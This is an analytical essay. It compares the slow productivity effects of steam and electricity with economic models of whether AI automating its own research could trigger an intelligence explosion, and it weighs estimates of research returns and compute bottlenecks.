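Early steam engines were uneconomical for most users. Engines before Watt's burned about 30 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour. Watt's burned 12.5 pounds, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century burned 5, and those of the early twentieth century burned 2. High pressure required better boilers, which textile mills could use economically only from the early 1840s. Engineers put much more effort into high pressure after 1850, when the theory of heat explained why it saved fuel. Steamships also needed cheap, high-quality steel for lighter hulls. Until then, coal took up so much space on board that long voyages were unprofitable.

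Even the growth of horsepower depended on metallurgy and physics. Historians also credit factors less directly connected to the engine. Times Higher Education's *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise*, a review of the historian Tony Wrigley's work, lists a climate that allowed farms to become more productive, terrain suited to water transport, and political and social conditions that allowed trade to grow. More productive farms meant that fewer people had to grow food. Canals helped Birmingham and Manchester grow before the railways arrived.

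Finance and law mattered too. By 1855 the capital invested in British railways equalled 30% of a year's national output. Railway companies had to raise this money from large numbers of investors, and they needed acts of Parliament to buy land along their routes. The economic historian Joel Mokyr emphasises scientific culture, especially the habit of sharing useful knowledge between scholars and craftsmen.

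Growth accounts don't measure any of these changes separately, so historians can show that they accompanied growth more easily than they can say how much each one caused. This also weakens the critics' comparison. Besiroglu's guess that changes in farming, law and finance were perhaps as important as mechanical power is reasonable, but no table like the one above supports it.

A companion paper, *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2004), found that technological change as a whole, including improvements built into new machines, accounted for the entire acceleration in British output per worker. This finding helps the critics less than steam's small share does. If many inventions together produced the acceleration, the Industrial Revolution was much more than a rise in horsepower, but that also fits Mowshowitz's reply that people overcome other bottlenecks by reasoning.

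### Was coal indispensable?

Wrigley gave energy a far larger role than Crafts's figures suggest. Campop (2024), a Cambridge group that studies population history, explains that he called the pre-industrial economy "organic" because nearly all its energy came from plants. Food and fodder fuelled human and animal muscle, and wood supplied heat. Growing all of these took land, which was limited. In a summary for VoxEU, Wrigley noted that if ironmakers had kept using charcoal, producing iron on the scale of the mid-nineteenth century would have required covering all of Britain with woodland.

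Coal removed that limit because it stores the plant growth of millions of years. It supplied about 11% of the energy used in England and Wales in the 1560s, half by the early 1700s and 92% in the 1850s. Total energy use rose 28-fold over those three centuries, or about fivefold per person. Wrigley called access to energy beyond the yearly growth of plants a "sine qua non" of escaping the old limits. His main question was why growth continued when Adam Smith and David Ricardo had expected it to stop. He thought historians had neglected this question in favour of how growth began.

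Most of the coal England burned before 1800 provided heat rather than mechanical power. Households burned it in fireplaces, and manufacturers used it to boil salt and dye cloth. *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels*, a Soft Machines blog post that uses Wrigley's data, reports that coal use grew by about 1.7% a year between 1560 and 1800 and that process heat drove the early switch to coal. Mechanical power and energy are therefore separate possible causes of the Industrial Revolution. Horsepower figures leave out most of this early coal use, and an argument that the role of mechanical power is overrated does not show that the role of energy is overrated too.

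Robert Allen, another economic historian, argues that prices linked coal to invention. In his account, British wages were high and British coal was cheap, so machines that burned coal to save labour were worth developing in Britain but often not elsewhere. Crafts's history of the steam engine gives an example of the same logic. Engineers in Cornwall, where coal was expensive, worked hard on engines that saved fuel, but Lancashire mill owners, who had cheap coal nearby, did not adopt them.

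If Wrigley and Allen are right, cheap energy was necessary for sustained growth. It was not sufficient, since the coal was there long before that growth began.

### Why a small contribution can come from an essential input

Crafts and Wrigley can both be right, because they answer different questions. Growth accounting weights each input by its share of income, so it can give a small weight to an input that is cheap but essential. Crafts himself warned that the method does not show how much slower growth would have been without the technology.

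A hypothetical economy makes this concrete. Let its output *Y* depend on energy *E* and on everything else *X*, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and let energy earn 2% of income:

*Y* = 1 / (0.98/*X* + 0.02/*E*)

All three quantities start at 1. If energy doubles, output rises by only 1%, so a growth account would record a trivial contribution from energy. If energy falls by half, output drops by 2%. But if 99% of the energy disappears, output falls by 66%. The 2% share describes the effect of small changes in energy and can't be used to infer the effect of losing nearly all of it.

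Steam can look less important when we ask what would have happened without it. The economist Robert Fogel argued that without steam, investors would have put their money into something else and earned a normal return, so only the cost savings should count. Counting only those savings cuts steam's peak contribution to growth by about half, from 0.41 to 0.21 percentage points a year.

Steam also became harder to replace over time. In 1830 water wheels supplied as much power as steam engines, and building more of them might have made up for much of the loss of steam. By 1907 steam supplied 54 times as much power as water, and Britain probably had too few suitable rivers to replace it. An input that is only a convenience at first can become essential as the economy grows around it. A technology's small contribution today is therefore weak evidence about its later importance.

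### Electric motors in old factories

Electricity is a second test because it arrived in economies that had already industrialised. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and London and New York had power stations by 1881. Yet in 1899 electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half. David (1990), an economic historian at Stanford, wrote that an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

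He explained this by the layout of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and leather belts carried the motion to each machine, so the machines had to stand within reach of the shafts. Many of the first owners to electrify kept this system and just added motors, each turning a section of shaft for a group of machines. The later "unit drive" gave every machine its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one section for repairs while the rest kept running.

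Productivity in American manufacturing surged once firms built such factories. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) report that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. During the same decade, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80%.

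The labour market also contributed, and David and Wright give it as much attention as electricity. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to reorganise work. Electricity had also become much cheaper once large utilities replaced small generators in individual plants.

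Evidence from individual factories supports the view that layout mattered. In *Gains from factory electrification*, Damron (2025) followed 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Mills that electrified raised their output per worker by about 10% relative to mills that did not. They also installed more power and more spindles per worker, but this explained little of the gain, and they were no more likely to run night shifts. Damron attributes most of the gain to reorganisation. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were also more productive than those that combined it with steam or water. The mills chose when to electrify, so simultaneous improvements in management could account for part of the difference.

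Saving energy could not have been the main benefit of electrifying factories. Damron cites an estimate that energy made up only 0.5–3% of total production costs. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) concluded that electricity mattered mostly because it let factories get more output from the same machines and workers.

### Slow for the country, fast near the dam

*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020, revised 2024) poses a serious challenge to the view that electricity raised productivity only after a long wait for new factories. It argues that electricity came slowly to most places but raised productivity quickly where it was cheap.

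Fiszbein and colleagues used American census data on industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940. Early power lines could not carry electricity far at a reasonable cost, so factories near hydroelectric plants had an advantage, especially in industries that used a lot of power. They measured the productivity gap between these industries and others, and compared how it changed in counties within 70 km of a hydroelectric plant and in counties farther away. This removes the effects of advantages shared by all industries in a county and of national trends within each industry.

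Growth near the plants was already faster by 1900. By 1920, an industry there at the 75th percentile of power needs had gained 10% in productivity over one at the 25th, compared with the same two industries far from hydropower. Power-intensive industries near the plants also reorganised within ten years of electricity's arrival, rather than over decades, using more capital and employing people in a wider variety of occupations.

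When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared only industries, they found the familiar long delay. The national figures showed this delay because they averaged a few places with cheap power and many without it. Consistent with this, Damron found that factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify than distant ones. He also found that corporations electrified more often than individual owners or partnerships, mainly because they had more capital.

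If the delay came mostly from rebuilding factories, firms may also need many years to reorganise around AI. If it came mostly from the cost of getting power to the factory, AI could spread faster, since most offices already have an internet connection. The economics writer Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, draws on Fiszbein and colleagues to argue that each technology brings quick gains wherever it becomes worth adopting, in "little local Singularities". Many local jumps at different times could add up to smooth national growth.

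### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay may also come from how statisticians measure investment. To use a general-purpose technology, firms need to invest in training, new procedures and redesigned work. A firm pays for these now and benefits later, as it does with machines, but statisticians mostly leave them out of national accounts because nobody sells them. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve.

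Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year, and their firm assigns ten of them to redesigning its work. Recorded output falls to 90 units from the same 100 workers, so measured productivity drops by 10%, although the ten are producing something valuable. Two years later the redesign is finished, all 100 return to production, and they make 115 units. Measured productivity jumps by 28%, which overstates the improvement because the accounts never recorded the two years of work that produced it. On a graph, the dip and later rise form a J.

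The model gives a reason not to dismiss a technology for flat productivity in its early years, but it does not show that a boom will follow. A firm that wastes ten workers on a useless redesign has the same early dip in productivity as a firm whose redesign works, and only their later figures differ.

### Steam engines did not do research

Steam power fed its own growth to some extent. Engines pumped water out of coal mines, and locomotives carried the coal that other engines burned. But only people could design a better engine, and the fuel efficiency of engines doubled only about every 35 to 40 years. Trammell and Korinek note that AI, unlike any earlier technology, might automate research and development.

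How much this would shorten the delays depends on what caused them. Crafts estimates that Watt's engine took about 80 years to have its main effect on productivity, and attributes the lag to the time people needed to understand steam's potential when science was still primitive. Faster research could have shortened that wait considerably, though workers would still have had to make the boilers and lay the track. The lag for electricity was about 40 years, and a lack of knowledge was a smaller part of the cause. David writes that farsighted engineers had already pictured the electrified factory by 1900. Many owners held off because their steam plants still worked, they lacked capital, or their sites were too far from a power line.

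## Would self-improvement speed up or run into diminishing returns?

AI systems already help to design better AI systems. If they come to do all of that work, more efficient software will let the same chips run more AI researchers, which will speed up progress. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. Progress will accelerate only if the research workforce grows faster than the work gets harder.

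METR (2026) attributes much of the confusion to conflicting definitions of "recursive self-improvement". Some writers use the term whenever AI's abilities feed back into improving AI, while others reserve it for feedback above a certain strength. Even sceptics accept that some feedback exists, so the dispute is about its strength.

### The tipping point

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report for Forethought, starts with a toy example. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and progress accelerates. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows down. The tipping point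 is four papers, which would take them two months, the same as the first doubling.

The general version uses a number *r*, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Let *C* be all the research effort so far and *S* the efficiency of the software, with both starting at 1:

*S* = *C*^*r*

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the number of researchers grows in proportion to *S*. Effort accumulates at a speed proportional to the number of researchers, so for some constant *k*

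d*C*/d*t* = *kS* = *kC*^*r*

Integrating d*t* = d*C*/(*kC*^*r*) from *C* to 2*C* gives the time that one doubling of effort takes (for any *r* other than 1):

doubling time = *C*^(1−*r*) × (2^(1−*r*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *r*))

Only the factor *C*^(1−*r*) changes as research goes on. Each doubling of *C* multiplies this factor by 2^(1−*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before. When *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes 12 months.

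| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Total time for ten doublings of effort | Software efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 3 months | 3.3 years | 32,768 times |
| 1 | the same | 12 months | 10 years | 1,024 times |
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 28 months | 30 years | 128 times |

At *r* = 1.5 the doublings take 12 months, 8.5 months, 6 months and so on. Their total never exceeds 12/(1 − 0.707), or about 41 months, however many there are. At *r* = 1.25 the limit is about 75 months, so a modest reduction in *r* adds almost three years.

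Eth and Davidson measure how long software takes to double, rather than effort. Each software doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last, which is 1.35 times at *r* = 0.7 and 0.63 times at *r* = 3. The threshold between slowing down and speeding up is still *r* = 1.

An *r* below 1 rules out runaway growth, but progress can still be very fast at first. In one of their examples, *r* is 0.9 and the first software doubling takes only three days. Software then doubles about 30 times in the first year, which they roughly equate with five years of progress at the 2025 pace. The second year adds roughly another year and a half at that pace.

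### Why the model reaches infinity and the world would not

If *r* = 1.5, the equation implies that software becomes infinitely efficient after 41 months. This result follows from assuming that *r* never changes and that every improvement instantly benefits every AI researcher.

Eth and Davidson argue that *r* must eventually fall to zero, because a fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of different programs. But they see no reason for improvement to stop just above human level. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and adulthood, while companies were already training leading AI systems with close to 10^26. This gap suggests that AI systems could learn much more efficiently, though estimates of the brain's computing power are uncertain.

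*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines the assumption that improvement is instant, and shows that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the time needed to go once around the feedback loop (the generation time) rapidly approaches zero. Suppose researchers always have to work with one version of the software for three months before the next is ready. With *r* = 1.5 and effort *C* measured in suitable units, each generation turns *C* into *C* + *C*^1.5. Starting from 1,000, effort reaches about 32,600 after one generation and about 5.9 million after two. Effort grows much faster than exponentially, but it is finite on every date.

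The distinction matters less in practice than in mathematics, since a rise from 1,000 to 5.9 million in six months would be an explosion by any ordinary standard. But it does mean that forecasters should not treat the 41 months as the date of an event.

### Estimates from chess engines and other software

Estimates of *r* come from the record of human research. The usual starting point is an equation by the economist Charles Jones, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply to software. If *E* is the amount of research effort at a given moment,

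(1/*S*) d*S*/d*t* = *θS*^(−*β*) *E*^*λ*

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency, and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *β* measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. The exponent *λ* measures how much having more people work at the same time helps, and it is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The returns to research effort are *r* = *λ*/*β*.

If AI systems take over the research, *E* grows in proportion to *S*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *S*^(*λ*−*β*). This rate rises over time when *λ* is larger than *β*, that is, when *r* is above 1. Progress can therefore accelerate even as improvements get harder to find (a positive *β*).

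The quickest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. This works if both have grown steadily for a long time, but can be badly wrong otherwise. Erdil and colleagues tested this method on Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually detailed records. They counted a gain of about 99 rating points as one doubling of efficiency, based on data on how much Stockfish's rating rises when it runs faster. They measured effort by the number of tests developers completed each day on the platform where they try out changes.

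Between 2013 and 2024, efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of 2.4. Erdil and colleagues instead fitted the full equation to 255 data points, allowing for random jumps such as the switch to neural networks in 2020, and got 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The same records can therefore imply either an explosion or a slowdown, depending on the method. The fitted figure is more trustworthy, but Erdil and colleagues caution that developers may put in more effort when a project looks promising, which would distort this estimate too.

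They had much less data for four other kinds of software:

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median estimate of *r* | Range with 90% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether logical conditions can all be true), 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
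| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints), 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but each estimate rests on a single observation, the average speed of progress over the whole period. Erdil and colleagues combined it with the number of people publishing on the subject and a starting assumption that gave *r* a median of 1 and a 90% range from about 0.03 to 37. The data narrowed that range a great deal but excluded values below 1 in only one of the four fields, SAT solvers. Erdil and colleagues based the doubling time for that field on the familiar two-year doubling of hardware and on one sentence in another paper's abstract, according to which algorithms contributed at least as much progress as hardware.

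Estimates of the return on research effort also depend on which researchers one counts. For a chess program, one could count the few people working on the leading engines or everyone in the world working on game-playing software. The small group starts from almost nothing and grows faster, which makes the same progress look like a poorer return on effort.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch's model of the economic effects of automation, takes its default value of 1.25 from this work. The parameter behind that value is uncertain by about a factor of ten, so the range extends far to both sides of the tipping point.

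### Adjusting the estimates upwards

Eth and Davidson regard the vision estimate as the best guide to modern AI, because the chess, SAT and linear programming results don't mainly concern deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems. They give three reasons to think the true *r* for AI software is higher.

One estimate of *r* comes from algorithms in general. A survey of many families of algorithms found a median improvement of 28% a year on very large problems. American employment in programming and the number of computer science degrees both grew by around 7% a year between 1970 and 2014. Dividing 28% by 7% gives an *r* of about 4. Eth and Davidson advise treating this figure with particular caution, which seems right because it relies on the same simple division that tripled the Stockfish estimate.

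Another reason is that the vision data cover only the efficiency of training. Developers also improve models after training, for example by fine-tuning them or giving them tools. Anthropic once informally estimated that this work was worth a threefold increase in training compute each year, about as much as better training algorithms. Eth and Davidson therefore allow for up to a doubling of *r*. But this adjustment holds only if effort on post-training grew no faster than effort on training. Post-training language models is a young specialty, so the number of people working on it may have grown much faster, in which case the returns to their work would be lower than the adjustment assumes.

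Finally, new models can do things that old ones could not, no matter how much was spent on running them. Eth and Davidson count a gain in ability as one doubling of software if it adds as much to AI's research output as running twice as many copies would. They suggest that this might double *r* again. Their final best guess for *r* is roughly 1 to 4, with high uncertainty. If the first doubling takes 12 months, an *r* of 1 means steady exponential growth for as long as *r* stays at 1, while an *r* of 4 means that all the doublings together take less than 14 months.

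Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives a reason not to add progress in capability and progress in efficiency together. In Tadepalli's model, greater capability lets AI take over a larger share of research tasks, while greater efficiency lets it do more of the tasks it has already taken over. If computing power and the human workforce are fixed, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and faster progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other.

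Tadepalli estimates that ability is probably improving fast enough for an explosion, but that efficiency is right at the threshold. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all other parameters combined. If this model is right, Eth and Davidson's adjustment for ability could raise *r* well above 1 even when efficiency is improving too slowly for an explosion.

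### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Estimates for the whole economy are much lower. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) found that American total factor productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15%. The paper's central estimate implies an *r* of about 0.32. If AI research had returns that low, each doubling of effort would take 1.6 times as long as the last, and self-improvement would soon become very slow.

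Erdil and colleagues reanalysed these data and came to doubt them. Productivity and research both rose so smoothly that, for estimating *λ* and *β* separately, the 66 yearly observations carry about as much information as three independent ones. They could not even reject the hypothesis that research effort, as Bloom and his co-authors measured it, had no effect on productivity. The low *r* looks fairly reliable if we assume that research does affect productivity, but that assumption is then the main support for it.

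Newer research suggests another explanation for the low figure. According to the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, Teresa Fort and colleagues followed American firms over more than four decades and examined the link between research spending and new ideas separately from the link between ideas and growth. Their results cast doubt on the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. National productivity could grow slowly because firms fail to turn good ideas into growth. That would make explosive economic growth less likely, but it would be weak evidence of how hard it is to improve AI software.

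The history of computer chips shows that even when ideas get harder to find, the difficulty may grow more slowly than AI could add researchers. Chip companies have had to keep spending more on research, yet Davidson estimated in an earlier report that the cost of computing power halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, or about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Eth and Davidson think these figures may be somewhat too high, because factories also improved through practice and larger production runs. Even half of those values would be well above 1.

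### How narrow is the path between explosion and fizzle?

Yudkowsky left the value of *k* open in 2013, but he had been more confident in his 2008 debate with Hanson. He argued then that an AI that rewrites itself should either level off or improve explosively, because a gradual takeoff would require precisely the right law of diminishing returns.

He is right about the distant future in the equation above, since only *r* = 1 gives steady exponential growth forever and there is no obvious reason for *r* to be exactly 1. But over any period that people could observe, values close to 1 give similar results. If the first doubling of cumulative effort takes a year, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, take ten years at *r* = 1, about seven and a half years at *r* = 1.1 and about fourteen years at *r* = 0.9. Growth would look gradual in all three cases. The range of *r* that produces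 gradual growth is narrow only if the process can continue through many more doublings before limits in hardware or in the problem itself change *r*.

Eth and Davidson also imagine people keeping growth near the middle by slowing AI when progress seems frightening and removing the barriers when it seems too slow. They compare this to governments imposing and lifting Covid restrictions as infections rose and fell.

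A high *r* for AI research would not settle the whole dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* Hanson recalls that one of their key disagreements was whether improving a few general abilities would improve all the others. Yudkowsky's argument therefore needs both a high return on self-improvement and gains that carry over to a wide range of abilities.

### Is the present loop too weak?

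The 2026 calculations put more weight on how AI development works now. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Wu (2026) represents AI progress as a diagram of arrows. Each arrow has an elasticity, which is how much a 1% rise at one end changes the other. Net acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop.

For example, suppose a 10% improvement in AI leads, after passing through every step, to a further 4% improvement, then another 1.6%, and so on. Ignoring compounding, the total is 10%/(1 − 0.4), or about 17%. As in Chalmers's example of shrinking gains, the loop amplifies progress but cannot sustain it. To sustain progress, each round would have to return the full 10%, which corresponds to Yudkowsky's threshold of *k* = 1.

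Wu's rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. In a September 2026 guest post for Noahpinion, the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam similarly estimated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. By the measure in the example above, each 10% improvement now leads to a further improvement of only 1 or 2 percentage points, so the loop turns an initial 10% into about 11 to 12.5% in total.

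Naam expects AI to become superhuman in fields such as formal mathematics, where computers can generate unlimited practice and check the answers. He also expects AI to eventually improve itself without human help. But he thinks AI research faces diminishing returns at every step, and that a runaway process would require a major conceptual breakthrough. He cites OpenAI's own records, which show that its systems still need human help with some short research tasks, as evidence that full automation is not close.

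We can't infer how strong the loop will be later from its weakness today. People still do much of AI research, which limits the overall effect of better AI. If the loop doubled in strength every year, it would close the gap of 5 to 10 times within four years. Nobody has shown that it is growing that fast, but Wu finds that it is strengthening, so the trend matters at least as much as the current level.

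Diminishing returns at every step are not enough to prevent an explosion either. At *r* = 1.5, each doubling of software efficiency takes 59% more work than the last, but the AI workforce also doubles each time, so progress accelerates. Naam reserves his category of runaway self-improvement for "accelerating returns", which is a stricter condition than the model requires, unless he means returns after counting the larger workforce. He says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that better data could change his conclusion.

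His case is stronger on whether more AI researchers can do proportionately more research. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he looks at experiments in which many AI agents work on a problem in parallel. Adding agents often gets a problem solved sooner, but it does little to help the group solve harder problems, and the gains may stop altogether. In Jones's equation, this would mean a low *λ*. If *β* is 0.7, a *λ* of 1 gives an *r* of 1.43 and progress accelerates, but a *λ* of 0.5 gives an *r* of 0.71 and progress slows down.

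By contrast, Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to get in each other's way less than human researchers do, because AIs can copy themselves after forming a plan and share memories directly. Experiments support Naam, though he admits there are fewer than he would like. However, a research field contains thousands of separate problems, and agents that cannot help each other with one hard problem can still work on different ones. The experiments therefore matter more if AI progress depends on a few very hard discoveries than if it comes from many small improvements.

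### Choosing the axes

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas (2026) also doubt that an explosion is likely. They show that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of it has required more research spending. They estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

As with computer chips, that conclusion makes an explosion less likely but does not put *r* below 1. How fast the price of progress rises also depends on the unit used to measure progress. A common choice is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score for each AI model. Naam cites a rule of thumb from Epoch that a five-point gain on this index corresponds to roughly doubling the length of task that AI can complete. The table applies that rule to an imaginary company that starts with an AI that can do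 one-minute tasks, then triples its research budget and gains 15 points every year.

| Year | Research spending | Cost per ECI point gained | Length of task at the end of the year | Cost per extra minute of task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | $67 million | 8 minutes | $143 million |
| 2 | $3 billion | $200 million | 64 minutes | $54 million |
| 3 | $9 billion | $600 million | 512 minutes | $20 million |

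In the third year, the company pays nine times as much per point as in the first, but only about a seventh as much per minute. A critic could cite the third column as proof of diminishing returns, and an enthusiast could cite the last column as proof of the opposite. Erdil and colleagues make the general point that, for a performance measure *X*, it is often unclear whether to put *X*, its logarithm or its exponential into the equation, and that the choice can change the result completely.

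One way to choose is by how much more AI research the new system gets done, because that is what matters for the feedback loop. Eth and Davidson define their unit of software this way, but they admit the definition is murky until AI can do all of the research. Wu separates "narrow" ability at AI research benchmarks from "broad" ability at economically valuable tasks, since systems could get better at the benchmarks without getting much better at anything else. Wu's paper also lists measurements that AI companies could feasibly share with the public.

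Spending is an equally awkward measure of research effort. When companies compete for the same few researchers and chips, they pay more for each, so doubling the budget buys less than twice as much research. Part of the rising cost of AI progress may come from these higher prices rather than from harder problems. Counting researchers avoids this problem but ignores the growing amount of computing power each researcher has for experiments. Nearly all the software estimates of *r* come from years when computing power per researcher was rising quickly, so some of the progress attributed to research effort may have come from the added computing power.

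## Could better software alone drive the process, with computing power fixed?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, because they can rarely prove on paper that a new training method works. They train one model with the change and one without it, compare the two, and repeat the test at a larger size if the result looks good. If AI systems give a company a thousand times as many researchers while its stock of chips stays the same, each researcher gets a thousandth of the computing power for these tests. A software-only explosion would require research to keep accelerating despite this limit.

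Wu notes that AI development needs computing power to run experiments, run the AI researchers and train the next model, and that a shortage for any of these uses could weaken the feedback loop. Tadepalli's model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out shortages for experiments and training, so its 49% chance of an explosion applies only if those shortages don't interfere.

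### How far extra researchers can go on the same chips

Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Tom Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

*R* = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*K*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *L* is research labour, *K* is computing power and *R* is the speed of research, and all three start at 1. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *ρ*). Davidson gives labour and computing power equal weights of ½ for simplicity.

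Suppose *K* stays at 1 while *L* grows without limit. If *ρ* is negative, *L*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero and *R* approaches a ceiling of (½)^(1/*ρ*). The ceiling is 2 at *ρ* = −1 (an elasticity of 0.5) and 32 at *ρ* = −0.2 (an elasticity of 0.83). As *ρ* approaches zero, the elasticity approaches 1 and the formula becomes *R* = √*L*, which has no ceiling. The table shows how many times faster research becomes.

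| Research labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.71 | Elasticity 0.83 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

Epoch AI has pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, and argued that an elasticity that low would end a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson reports that economists' estimates for various parts of the economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100.

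With a ceiling on research speed, software keeps improving but progress stops accelerating. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, and once research reaches its top speed, it can't go faster to compensate. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that with an elasticity below 1, runaway growth would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers would then eventually cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Still, a 32-fold ceiling would be dramatic for a while, since a year's worth of research would take about eleven days.

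The absence of a ceiling doesn't guarantee an explosion either. When the elasticity is exactly 1 and researchers and computing power have equal weights, a hundred times as many researchers do only ten times as much research, so the returns to research effort, *r*, would have to exceed 2 rather than 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an Epoch post by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, gives computing power a weight of two thirds because AI companies spend roughly that share of their research money on it, which raises the threshold to 3. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that Ho and Whitfill's own central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9.

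### What AI companies' budgets suggest

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of this elasticity for leading AI companies. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that a company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and computing power for the research it wants to do, so the way the mix responds to prices should reveal the company's elasticity. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of computing power, a company with an elasticity of 2 will use about 20% more computing power per employee, while one with an elasticity of 0.5 will use about 5% more.

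Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the amount of it per employee rose even faster than the relative price fell. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means a large supply of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

They then counted near-frontier experiments, which are tests close in size to a company's largest training runs, instead of raw computing power. Those runs grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to computing power, which suggests they had no good replacement for it. With this measure, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, adding researchers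 achieves nothing without more experiments.

The two estimates point in opposite directions because the price of computing power fell relative to wages while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Whitfill and Wu don't know which measure is right. If raw computing power were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should have left the estimate about the same, but it fell from 2.58 to −0.10.

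But the lower figure depends on a very rough assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, even though they want to measure the effect of a scarcity of those experiments. They warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

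The higher estimate, 2.58, is also uncertain. Calculating the price of computing power differently lowers it to 0.89, about one standard error below the threshold of 1. At 0.89, Davidson's formula gives a ceiling of roughly 300, which would allow an enormous but limited acceleration. The data are therefore consistent with anything from no benefit to a software-only explosion that fixed computing power barely slows.

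### The dispute over hardware and ideas

Besiroglu and Erdil argued in their 2025 interview with Patel that the history of software suggests software and computing power are complements. Besiroglu said that traditional software improved by about 30% a year, roughly as fast as hardware. Progress in AI algorithms sped up in the deep learning era, when companies also began adding computing power faster. He added that new algorithms tend to come from laboratories with many chips rather than from universities, and that several of the biggest advances were ways to use hardware better. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, lets chips process a text in parallel. FlashAttention makes one of the transformer's main operations more efficient.

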